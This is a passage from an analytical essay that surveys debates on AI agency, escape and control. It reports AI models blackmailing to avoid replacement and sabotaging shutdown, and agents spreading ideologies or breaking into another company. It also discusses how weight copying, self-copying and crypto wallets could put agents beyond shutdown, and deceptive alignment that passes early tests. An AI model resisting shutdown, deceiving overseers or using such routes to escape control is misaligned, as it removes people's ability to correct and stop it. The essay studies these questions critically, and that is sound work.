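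Costa's main example is a study that Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic put leading models from several companies in invented scenarios and found that models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail or similar conduct when this was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. It called this "agentic misalignment". Costa objects that "agentic" only means that the model has a harness, but that the word presupposes an agent, which the researchers then find in their results. Grammar makes this harder to avoid, since a sentence such as "the model blackmailed the executive" needs a subject. Drawing on Nietzsche, Costa thinks that this subject doesn't refer to anything in the machine.

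Timaite and Castelle make a related complaint about experiments on deception. In some of them, researchers tell the model that it wants to achieve something that involves deceiving someone, and then report that the model deceives. Timaite and Castelle compare this to Azande divination, in which a witch-doctor assumes there is a hidden culprit and uses the proper instruments to find one.

Some of the human qualities people see in a model do belong to it, however. According to *Transforming Agency*, training on human texts and human ratings has already given the model a human shape, so it is unsurprising that people treat it as human. Seeing a model this way may help people predict its behavior, whereas seeing a face in a cloud doesn't help them predict where the cloud will go. For example, someone who expects a model to respond to a threat as characters in stories do may well be right.

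The usual reply to the charge is that functional agency is enough for harm. A system's effect on other people depends on its outputs and its access. If we can predict those outputs by treating the system as pursuing a goal, we have grounds for worry and can leave open whether it has reasons or a life. A chess program, for example, can win games even though it has nothing at stake. If a model with an email account sends a blackmail message, the executive receives it whether or not anything in the machine intended it. Clark relies on a version of this reply when he sets aside the question of self-awareness.

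I think this reply succeeds against anyone who says that AI agents cannot be dangerous because they are not real agents. But it does not justify every experiment. If the researchers supplied the goal, we learn from the result what a model will do for that goal, but very little about whether it would have pursued anything similar without them.

A functional agent also need not have lasting aims. A system can pursue a goal skillfully during a task and have no goal once the task ends. An agent that blocks its own shutdown in one scenario may help write the shutdown script when given a different prompt. Knowing that a system is a functional agent is therefore not enough to predict that it will leave its makers and pursue its own ends for months. Its aims would also have to survive changes of task, prompt and perhaps weights.

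### A resource or a tool

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, has developed this last point into a general proposal. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, he recommends asking what we can build with AI and how to organise it, instead of what "the AI" will want. He rejects what he calls the "creature frame", the view that anything intelligent enough will try to preserve itself and resist constraints, as animals do.

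Drexler argues that AI systems and animals are selected for different things. Evolution selected whole organisms, and those that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so survival shaped every ability an animal has. Training adjusts an AI system's weights to reduce errors on tasks, and researchers keep the designs and data that produce useful results. Neither process targets the system's own survival. Drexler compares this to breeding dogs and cattle, which people selected for being useful and pleasing, often making them less fit for the wild. He argues that the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one.

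Drexler accepts that AI systems behave in goal-directed ways, including ways that look like self-preservation. This behavior can come from human writing, from reinforcement learning (training by reward) or from a design that keeps a goal in place. He calls it "contingent" agency, as opposed to the "foundational" drives of an animal, and thinks developers can train it away or design around it. He also accepts instrumental convergence, the thesis that many goals give reasons to seek the same means, but only for systems that pursue final goals.

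Drexler proposes splitting large undertakings into separate functions, as organisations already do. Some models would draft competing plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose among them. Other systems would then carry out limited tasks with limited authority, and still others would monitor the results. Drexler thinks the models could have any level of intelligence, even superhuman, without anybody having to build a single agent with lasting goals, though he says this approach reduces risks and does not eliminate them.

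Much of this seems right to me as a description of what training rewards. I am less convinced by Drexler's view of the burden of proof. He says his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous autonomous agent, while he needs only to show that some safe designs exist. But a person who fears a breakout doesn't need the universal claim, because one capable system with persistent aims might be enough. Even if safer designs exist, a company could still build a less safe one if customers will pay for it. An aim that is contingent could also still be dangerous while it lasts.

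Drexler worries that AI systems will become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media feeds already are, and will weaken human judgment in the process. This could happen without any AI breaking free, and it fits the view that AI is part of a social and technical system.

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an essay published with the Oxford Internet Institute, calls AI a tool. It responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan identifies three ways people talk about AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. She thinks that calling AI a competitor takes agency away from people and gives it to machines, or really to those who control the machines. She also rejects calling it a collaborator, because collaborators need a similar capacity for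 intentional action and moral responsibility, which current AI systems lack. She concludes that AI is a tool that people use for their own purposes.

Her case depends on a demanding definition of an agent as something that acts with forethought, intentionality, "self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity". She writes that machines are currently not capable of these, but does not argue for this at any length. An AI agent that drafts a plan and corrects it after an error does something that at least resembles forethought. A defender of the functional account could accept her definition and still expect the same behaviour from the machine.

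Margaryan also says that AI *should* remain firmly under human control, which seems to me the stronger part of the essay. This is advice about what to build and how to use it, and one can accept it without agreeing that AI is incapable of agency. The advice matters most if AI systems could come to behave in ways their users did not choose. People could lose control even if AI is only a tool. Margaryan cites J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals while computers did the routine work, but admitted that people might end up staying involved more to help the machines than to be helped by them.

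## Whether an AI can be separated from what it runs on

People can lose control of an AI system without anything having escaped, and an escape is harder to define than it looks. When a prisoner escapes, the body, the memories and the wish to leave all go together. With an AI system, the equivalents of these can be separated. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, uses the example of the mountaineer Reinhold Messner. Nobody who reads that Messner reached the summit of Everest asks whether his body or his mind got there. If someone reports that an AI has escaped its data centre, we do need to ask which part of it left.

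### What would have to leave

The essay takes its title from Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Pando can be counted as 47,000 trees, since felling one trunk would leave the rest standing, or as a single organism weighing 6,600 tons. Neither count is wrong, and the essay argues that AI systems are at least as hard to count.

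People in AI safety usually treat each set of model weights as one AI. By that definition, an AI leaves whenever someone copies its weights to an outside computer, even though the original stays where it was and even if nobody ever runs the copy.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that an agent would escape if its weights were copied. An agent's goals may depend on its memory, instructions or the helpers it works with, none of which are in the weights file. Its goals may also be "indexical", meaning that they are achieved only if this very agent achieves them. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when her friend climbs it. Likewise, an agent that wanted to finish its own task would gain nothing from a copy working for somebody else in another country.

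There is little evidence on whether current models treat their copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt added that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the added sentence also makes the scenario more dramatic, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might resist more for that reason alone.

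If the AI is whatever a user is talking to, then Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes it to be a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread. A thread continues even if the company switches models partway through. Threads routinely move between data centres, and this is not considered an escape. To take a thread out of the company's control, somebody would have to copy the record of the conversation and continue it elsewhere. Copying the model's weights would not move the thread.

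Chalmers holds that a different model could continue the thread. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because a model carries forward far more than the transcript. As it processes each word, it stores intermediate results and uses them for every later word. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicting what comes after 100 words or word fragments draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions. Another machine with the same weights could recompute the intermediate results from the transcript, but a different model would produce different ones.

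Counting agents is harder still when they work in groups. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks an AI agent to improve its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and a cluster of small open-source models probes the router. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems had used a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues argue for counting whatever pursues one coherent set of goals as a single unit, which might be one conversation or all the copies together.

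By this standard, an AI could spread without anyone copying its weights, because agents can pass on goals in messages. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested this with teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent's prompt gave it an ideology to spread, and it could only send the others private messages. The ideology counted as having spread to an agent if that agent's memory file clearly advocated it at the end. "AI supremacy" spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideologies, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily.

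The researchers had bred these prompts over several generations to spread well, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what agents do by themselves. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

The last candidate is a recurring character. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing search engine produced a chatbot persona called Sydney, which became famous for its odd attitude to people. Microsoft withdrew Sydney within weeks, but transcripts and articles about it had already spread across the internet, and they entered the training data of later models. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models from five companies write fables, some with only the system prompt "You are Sydney." Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic trained more than two years after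 Microsoft withdrew the persona, reproduced the original Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases when it played the character.

Users also move characters on purpose. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay about people who form intense attachments to chatbot personas, reports that these users fairly often move a persona from ChatGPT to other models, and that the chatbot often seems to have suggested the move.

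It is doubtful that Sydney "survived" in any strong sense. Milička and Bednářová note that the recreated version may not closely match the original, because so much of the training text is commentary about Sydney. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes recognising a character from showing that the same entity has returned. An actor can play a recognisable Churchill without being Churchill. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) lists several more proposals for what should count as the individual, so philosophers are not close to agreement.

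The same events therefore count as leaving on some of these answers and not on others.

| If "the AI" is | Someone copies the weights to an outside server | A user recreates the character on another company's model | The developer shuts down its own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | It has left, and is also still there | It has not left | It survives wherever a copy exists |
| One conversation | It has not left | It has not left, unless the user takes the record along | It stops, though someone with the record might resume it |
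| A group of agents with one goal | It has left if the new copy takes up the goal | It has left if the recreated character takes up the goal | It survives in any member that runs elsewhere |
| A recurring character | It can now appear outside | It has left, as far as the likeness goes | It survives in other models' training data |

The weights and the group matter more than the character when judging danger. A copied model may run where its developer can't control it. An Anthropic model playing Sydney is still under Anthropic's control, and the company can retrain the model or close the account.

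### Four meanings of "separate"

Even if we agree on what "the AI" is, the claim that it is inseparable from its infrastructure is ambiguous, because "separate" can mean at least four things.

- *Distinctness*: the AI and the infrastructure are different things, so one can change while the other stays the same. A developer can load new weights onto the same chips.
- *Portability*: the AI can run somewhere else. Weights can run on any suitable chips.
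- *Self-sufficiency*: the AI needs no infrastructure at all. No AI system is separate in this sense, and nobody in the dispute thinks that one could be.
- *Freedom from control*: whoever owns the infrastructure cannot stop or correct the AI.

Defenders of the embedded view are right that AI systems are not self-sufficient. But needing a data centre does not necessarily put a system under the control of the data centre's owners, as ordinary cases of dependence show.

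One thing can depend on another without being controlled by it. People need food every day, but grocers do not control how they live. A tenant needs her landlord's building, but he cannot tell her how to vote, and if he tries she can move. A firm can do nothing without its staff, yet most employees have little influence over what it does. The clearest case is a virus, which cannot reproduce outside a host's cells. It depends on the host more completely than a tenant depends on a landlord, yet the host may be unable to get rid of it.

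These comparisons understate how strictly an AI system depends on its infrastructure. Tenants have legal rights, which AI systems lack, and a person can go without food for days, whereas a chip stops computing as soon as the power fails. A landlord who could evict people instantly and lawfully would have much more power over tenants, but he could make a tenant homeless only if he knew which flat to clear and the tenant had nowhere else to go. Likewise, cutting the power stops an AI system only if the operator knows where it is running and it cannot run elsewhere.

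### When dependence gives control

Dependence sometimes gives a supplier control. A town under siege needs food just as it did before, but one army now decides whether any gets in, whereas the town previously had many suppliers. A supplier, or a few acting together, can control a dependent party only if that party cannot replace them in time. The supplier must also be able to cut off the supply, know that there is a reason to do so, and be willing to accept what it would lose.

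A commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers meets the first two conditions well, because no one else has the weights and the developer can stop serving them. The other two are less certain. A developer may not notice that one agent among millions is doing something harmful, and it may hesitate to interrupt a service that customers pay for. A company that only rents out the chips usually knows even less about what runs on them.

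Once someone has copied an AI's weights, the copy still needs a data centre, but not any particular one, so the supplier is easier to replace. Each owner can switch off the copy on its own machines, but no single owner can switch off every copy.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to use this dependence. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. The company would hold the money and compute that its agents need. If the agents broke the law, a court could take some of those resources, so agents that wanted to achieve their goals would have a reason to obey it. They would also have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this to sort a confusing set of copies into units that a court can recognise. The threat of losing resources would be weak, however, if agents could easily get compute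 outside the scheme.

### Agents made of their surroundings

The embedded view also has a more philosophical form, in which an AI made of the same machinery it acts on might not be an agent at all. Researchers who study agents have addressed this problem directly, mostly without language models in mind.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with the agent of textbook theory, represented by Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. His problem is to find the action *a* that maximizes some score *f(a)*.

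The most developed model of such an agent is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes. It gives a program *q* of length ℓ(*q*) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so simpler explanations count more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Computers can run every environment that AIXI considers, but no computer could carry out AIXI's own calculation in full, so AIXI cannot exist in any of those environments.

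Real agents are like Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. No screen or controller separates her from it. She is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. She can think about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

This makes it surprisingly hard to say what choosing is. Suppose Emmy can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. If she knows herself well, she may already be certain that she will take the $10. To decide rationally she should compare this with taking the $5. Let *A* be "Emmy takes the $5" and *B* any possible result. The usual formula is

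P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

She is certain that she won't take the $5, so P(A) is 0, and so is P(A and B). The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that relies on logical proof can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. It may prove that taking the $10 would earn nothing, and so take the $5. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Löb's theorem guarantees that the agent will find this proof if it searches long enough.

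Hutter has since worked on the problem himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They aim to state precisely the common criticisms of AIXI as an embedded agent and to prove that the failures occur.

The embedded view is right that an agent need not have a sharp boundary, and that where one draws it can be partly a matter of choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same code and the same experiences. Depending on where Emmy draws the line around "herself", she might think she controls one of them or both. The same uncertainty arises for the seventeen copies in the household story.

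Emmy is still an agent. She has goals and tries to act on them, and the difficulty is in describing how she does it. We, too, are made of the same matter as our surroundings and can't step outside them, but nobody thinks this means we don't act. Being part of the machinery is therefore a poor reason to deny that an AI is an agent.

*Embedded Agency* does not show that any language model has goals. It assumes that its example agent, Emmy, has goals and examines how she could pursue them. It also uses "embedded" differently from people who describe AI as part of a social system. Emmy is part of the physical world, but the paper does not describe a company that owns her or pays for her electricity.

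An AI agent of 2026 falls somewhere between Alexei and Emmy. Its text input and output are much like a screen and a controller, but many agents can also write to files that the harness later feeds back to them. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideologies lasted because agents wrote them into memory files, which survived when the rest of the agent's context was gone. Such a file is part of the agent's surroundings and also helps determine its next action.

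### Open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Many AI systems therefore already run outside their makers' control, but hardly anyone says they have escaped. Their developers released the weights on purpose, and a person or company started each copy.

An open-weight model is distinct from any particular machine and easy to move to another, though it isn't self-sufficient. Its maker doesn't control it, but whoever runs a copy controls that copy, and can do so more deeply than any customer of a commercial service could.

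A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows how much a model's description of itself can depend on data stored while it runs. They gave Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a conversation that had gradually led it to describe itself as conscious. They then changed some of the intermediate results that the model had stored from its own earlier replies, but not the text of the conversation. Before the change, the model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. Afterwards, it called itself a language model all ten times. On twelve further questions, its average score on a scale from 0 (ordinary assistant) to 9 (the "conscious" character) fell from 5.5 to 2.1. These results are preliminary and come from one model, but they show that researchers outside Alibaba could change how the model described itself by editing what it had stored.

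When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the model, but the model still depends on the people who run copies of it. This counts against treating the developer's loss of control as the moment of danger. The model as a whole is still harder to control, because the people who run copies do not act together. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, a government would have to find every copy, and some owners would refuse to delete theirs. An agent built on open weights also has no developer account to close, which removes one of the simplest ways to stop it.

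### Agents with their own money

An agent that runs on open weights still needs somebody to pay for its server. Some software developers are trying to remove that need too by giving agents cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone with the secret key to a wallet can spend the money in it, and the system does not check whether the key holder is a person.

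Some companies say this has already produced independent agents. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* describes an agent that writes a newsletter, collects subscriptions and pays for its own hosting. It calls this a "sovereign agent" and says such agents exist, citing an AI cartoonist that EigenCloud built. However, Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that current agents have no legal identity and cannot hold assets. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a program can have the key to a wallet, and so control the money, without the law recognising it as the owner.

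Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a stricter definition. A self-sovereign agent works without human oversight, gets and spends enough resources to keep itself going without a fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change. They describe four levels on the way there. At level 1 an agent has tools but a human sponsor pays for everything. It reaches level 2 when it can pay its own costs:

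E[R] ≥ C_op

E[R] is the AI's expected revenue over some period, and C_op is its operating cost over the same period. At level 3 the AI can set up copies of itself on new machines, and at level 4 it can also revise its own methods and code.

Level 2 is the clearest example of an agent that has money but still depends on its host. The agent may have a full wallet, but if it runs on one host and that host shuts it down, it cannot use the money. Qu and colleagues call this the "choke point". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, also argues that a wallet does not make an agent more intelligent or harder to switch off, since an administrator can still turn off the server. It adds that agents can already use ordinary payment services through software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that blockchains are useful for functions such as payments and lasting identifiers, but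 that they do not make agents trustworthy or settle who is legally responsible.

A project called Conway shows the choke point in practice. According to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, its agents, called automatons, have to earn enough to keep running. An automaton spends less as its balance falls and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can rent servers and models from a service called Conway Cloud without opening an account or proving anyone's identity. Conway Research told users that the project's creator had bought more machines for Conway Cloud so that there would be "more homes for automatons". An agent that rents only from Conway Cloud therefore still depends on its maker for servers, even though it pays for them itself. Conway Cloud also takes payment in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, and the issuers of the largest ones can freeze them.

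Other projects spread the agent over many hosts. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes agents that run on a blockchain network of protected hardware. The hardware is designed to stop a machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. This would prevent the kind of editing that Beckmann and Butlin did, though each owner could still unplug their machine.

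For an agent that copies itself, Qu and colleagues give a condition for lasting:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

For an AI to persist by copying itself, new copies must start faster than people remove old ones, and even then it may die out. In the simplest mathematical model, where each copy multiplies and disappears independently, a lineage that starts from one copy dies out with probability λ_takedown/λ_spawn. If copies start twice as fast as people remove them, that probability is one half. With ten copies already running, it falls to about one in a thousand. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If they all buy their model from one supplier, that supplier can stop every copy in a day, however fast they multiply.

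Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no full case exists yet. Their partial examples include Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. Most such systems have a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them. Qu and colleagues also argued in April 2026 that agents were too unreliable to earn a steady income. They cited the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, where the best agent had succeeded 2.5% of the time. That result dates from 2025, and they say language models are advancing rapidly, so it is a weak guide to what agents can earn now. The index also does not subtract the cost of running the agent, so even a high score would not show a profit.

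They expect central control by cloud companies and governments to make self-sovereign agents rarer without ruling them out. This seems right, since an agent needs only one willing host at a time, but early versions will probably also leave their makers some control. A developer who wants a share of the income can make all the copies use one wallet, then stop them from spending by emptying it.

Even the level 4 agent that Qu and colleagues analyse keeps the objective its developer gave it, such as earning money or staying in operation. It could keep running after its developer had lost interest or was gone, without ever wanting to escape. Someone would have launched it and then given up the means to stop it, perhaps deliberately, as an experiment.

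## The view that AI is part of a social and technical system

When a developer launches a self-sustaining agent and gives up the means to stop it, people who hold the embedded view would rather study that choice, and the money and machines behind it, than the agent. They include Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance; the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor; the political scientist Henry Farrell; the statistician Cosma Shalizi; and Kate Crawford, who writes about the materials and labour that go into AI. All six reject the idea that AI is turning into an independent actor, but for different reasons, and the events of 2026 have weakened some of those reasons more than others.

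### AI as something computers do together

In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), Mueller argues that the label "artificial intelligence" lumps together many different machine-learning applications. These applications share a digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software. Each is a product of all four, as a weather forecast is a product of satellites, ground stations, computers and forecasters. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether an AI application could break free of its infrastructure.

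The argument is mostly historical. In the 2024 version of the paper, Mueller goes back to the 1940s, when scientists already knew that computers could in principle learn and control things automatically, and ties the later progress of AI to improvements in the four components. In the 2025 paper, he uses three short case studies of large-scale machine learning since the rise of the internet to show that such applications were in use long before chatbots and raised the same public worries.

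Two examples from Narayanan and Kapoor's work illustrate the continuity between large language models and earlier forms of AI. The algorithms that choose posts for social media feeds are a form of AI, and people have blamed them for many social ills. Automated high-speed trading seems to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading automatically.

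The history isn't enough to support Mueller's conclusion that AI creates no distinctive problems. Aeroplanes grew out of bicycles and petrol engines, but they created a new problem, mid-air collisions. Some fears about AI do have precedents. Software had already spread beyond its author's control in 1988, when a student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended. It is harder to find an earlier program that worked out for itself how to break into another company, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face in July 2026.

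### Capability, power and slow institutions

Mueller would drop the word "AI", while Narayanan and Kapoor keep it but object to the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the label allows for enormous effects. The label does rule out the idea of AI as a new species that overtakes ours on a single scale of intelligence running from mice to people to machines. They don't think intelligence can be measured on such a scale, and they recommend focusing on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment.

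Capability is roughly what a system can do when given a task, while power also depends on what the system has access to. A model that could run a bank but only has permission to read one folder is very capable but has hardly any power. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. Growing capability might give AI systems more power, and more power might make them impossible to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step. Those people assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they work on alignment, which means giving it the right aims. Narayanan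 and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to hand over power to AI slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide whether to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit, with each stage taking time. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications used to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as scoring criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

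Safety is a large part of the reason. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what the physician already knew. Self-driving cars improved through much the same cycle of practice and correction as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because it wasn't safe to let them learn by crashing.

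Even harmless technologies can be slow to raise productivity. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer from all this that people would notice a dangerous system early. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody gives a new system that much authority. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

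A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass all of these early tests. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an important engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. How reassuring this is depends on how well those methods work, and slow adoption alone does not improve them.

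Many readers took "normal" to mean "unimportant". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They restated their thesis that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

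The guide also separates two arguments that readers had conflated, either of which can be accepted without the other. The economic argument is that better models will not remove the barriers to using them. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it. In September 2025, this did not seem "particularly hard" to Narayanan and Kapoor.

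### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

Farrell and Shalizi argue that language models most closely resemble markets and bureaucracies. They set out the idea in a 2025 paper in *Science* with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, and the two of them developed it in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They start from the work of Herbert Simon, an economist, political scientist and early AI researcher who stressed how little information one person can handle.

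Bakers who know the price of flour can supply a city with bread without tracking every farm, lorry and oven, which would be impossible. The price summarises facts about harvests, fuel and freight that the bakers will never learn, and leaves out nearly all the detail. A benefits form summarises a family's circumstances in a similar way. This lets officials process thousands of forms, but the missing detail also means that some families get decisions that make no sense.

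On this account, large models summarize written and visual culture much as markets summarize the economy. Training compresses a vast amount of text into a form that people can query in ordinary language. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is dealing indirectly with the people whose writing it was trained on, although it feels like a conversation with a machine. Farrell, Shalizi and their co-authors call it a category error to see such a model as developing into a self-motivated agent.

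This view isn't meant to reassure. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi wrote that the Singularity had already happened, and that we call it the industrial revolution. In his account, technology grew too fast for anyone to predict, daily life changed beyond recognition, and vast impersonal systems of markets and bureaucracies came to treat people as expendable. Shalizi wrote that these systems had an "implacable drive" to expand. He chose "drive" because "agenda" or "purpose" would make them sound too human.

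Engineers in Silicon Valley had started comparing language models to shoggoths, the shapeless servants that rebel against their masters in a story by H. P. Lovecraft. Farrell accepts the comparison and argues that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too, so people have lived among them for centuries.

Unlike a market, a language model can be run as an agent, and people give such agents email accounts and ask them to finish jobs by a deadline. The model's origin as a compressed library may explain where its abilities came from, but we can't infer from it what the agent will do with them.

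### Mines, labour and ownership

Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) starts further back in the supply chain, at a lithium mine in Nevada. She follows AI from minerals and energy through warehouse work and poorly paid data labelling to the companies and states that use it. She concludes that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, but consists of natural resources and human labour and serves those who already have power. In her view, describing AI as a mind without a body hides the people and places harmed in producing it.

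The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Crawford co-founded, focuses on ownership. In 2025 it published a critique of talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Recent AI has rested on the rule that more data and computing power make better models, which favours the few companies that already have both. The promise that AGI is close keeps investors paying for more data and computing power. The institute notes that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

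AI Now similarly complains that warnings of extinction advertise flawed products as all-powerful and feed an arms race with China. Its central argument is that AI has no momentum of its own, because companies choose to build larger systems and the US government chooses to help them, and either could stop.

The account of who gains from such talk is persuasive, but showing who profits from a belief does not show that the belief is false. Lock companies gain from the fear of burglars, for example, even though burglaries do happen.

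### Where these writers disagree

One disagreement is over how capable AI can become, and AI Now supports its case partly with doubts about this. It cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and it endorses the view that large models only reflect, compress and remix what people have made. But its main argument doesn't depend on these doubts. If a few companies own the chips, the data and the routes to customers, they will gain more power the better AI works, and AI Now itself says that AGI would concentrate power further.

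Mueller also doubts that AGI is possible. *The Myth of AGI* attributes the fear of AGI to three linked fallacies, including mistakes about machine goals and physical power. His claim about the digital ecosystem doesn't depend on this doubt, because a superintelligence would also run on that ecosystem.

Narayanan and Kapoor intend their economic argument to hold however fast capabilities improve, but their argument about control depends more on a limit on those capabilities. They write that the control problem is much more tractable if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them, and they believe this condition holds. Someone who rejects the condition can still agree with them about the economy but loses one of the main reasons to expect control to be easy.

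Writers also disagree about who is in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can be in charge. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI can develop in several directions, and that too much research aims to replace workers when it could help them. AI Now also sees the direction as a choice, but thinks a few firms make it for everyone else. If AI is like a market, as in Farrell's comparison, it isn't clear that anyone is steering it. Some critics of the industry reject the word "normal" altogether. Watters (2026), who writes about technology in education, gave a talk titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

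### From "embedded" to "under control"

The claim that AI is part of a larger system does not by itself imply that AI cannot act against its makers, though people sometimes argue as if it did.

1. An AI system works only as part of a system of machines, people and institutions.
2. Nothing that works only as part of such a system can act against the people who made it.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot act against its makers.

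Today's AI depends on the social and technical system around it, but dependence does not always bring control. A tenant depends on her landlord, for example, without being under his control. A place inside a system can even make an attack possible. Palace guards have overthrown many emperors, and in 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, brought down the bank with its own money. They could do this because they had access that strangers lacked. Companies that build AI agents into their daily work give those agents the same kind of access.

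A defender of the argument may answer that guards and traders have their own aims, whereas an AI system has none. If so, the lack of aims keeps the makers safe, and the AI's being part of a larger system gives them no extra protection.

Mueller examined five proposals for governing AI and found that real authority over it would require control of all four parts of the ecosystem at once. He offers this as a reason to regulate particular applications instead, but it also implies that nobody has such control today. That further weakens the inference that somebody controls AI because it is a function of its ecosystem.

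Markets and states are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that a system is safe because it is embedded in society. They consist of people, property and rules, and can't be separated from society, but that doesn't put them under anyone's command, as a finance minister learns in a currency crisis. These examples count against that idea but not against the view of Farrell and Shalizi, who themselves compare AI to markets and states.

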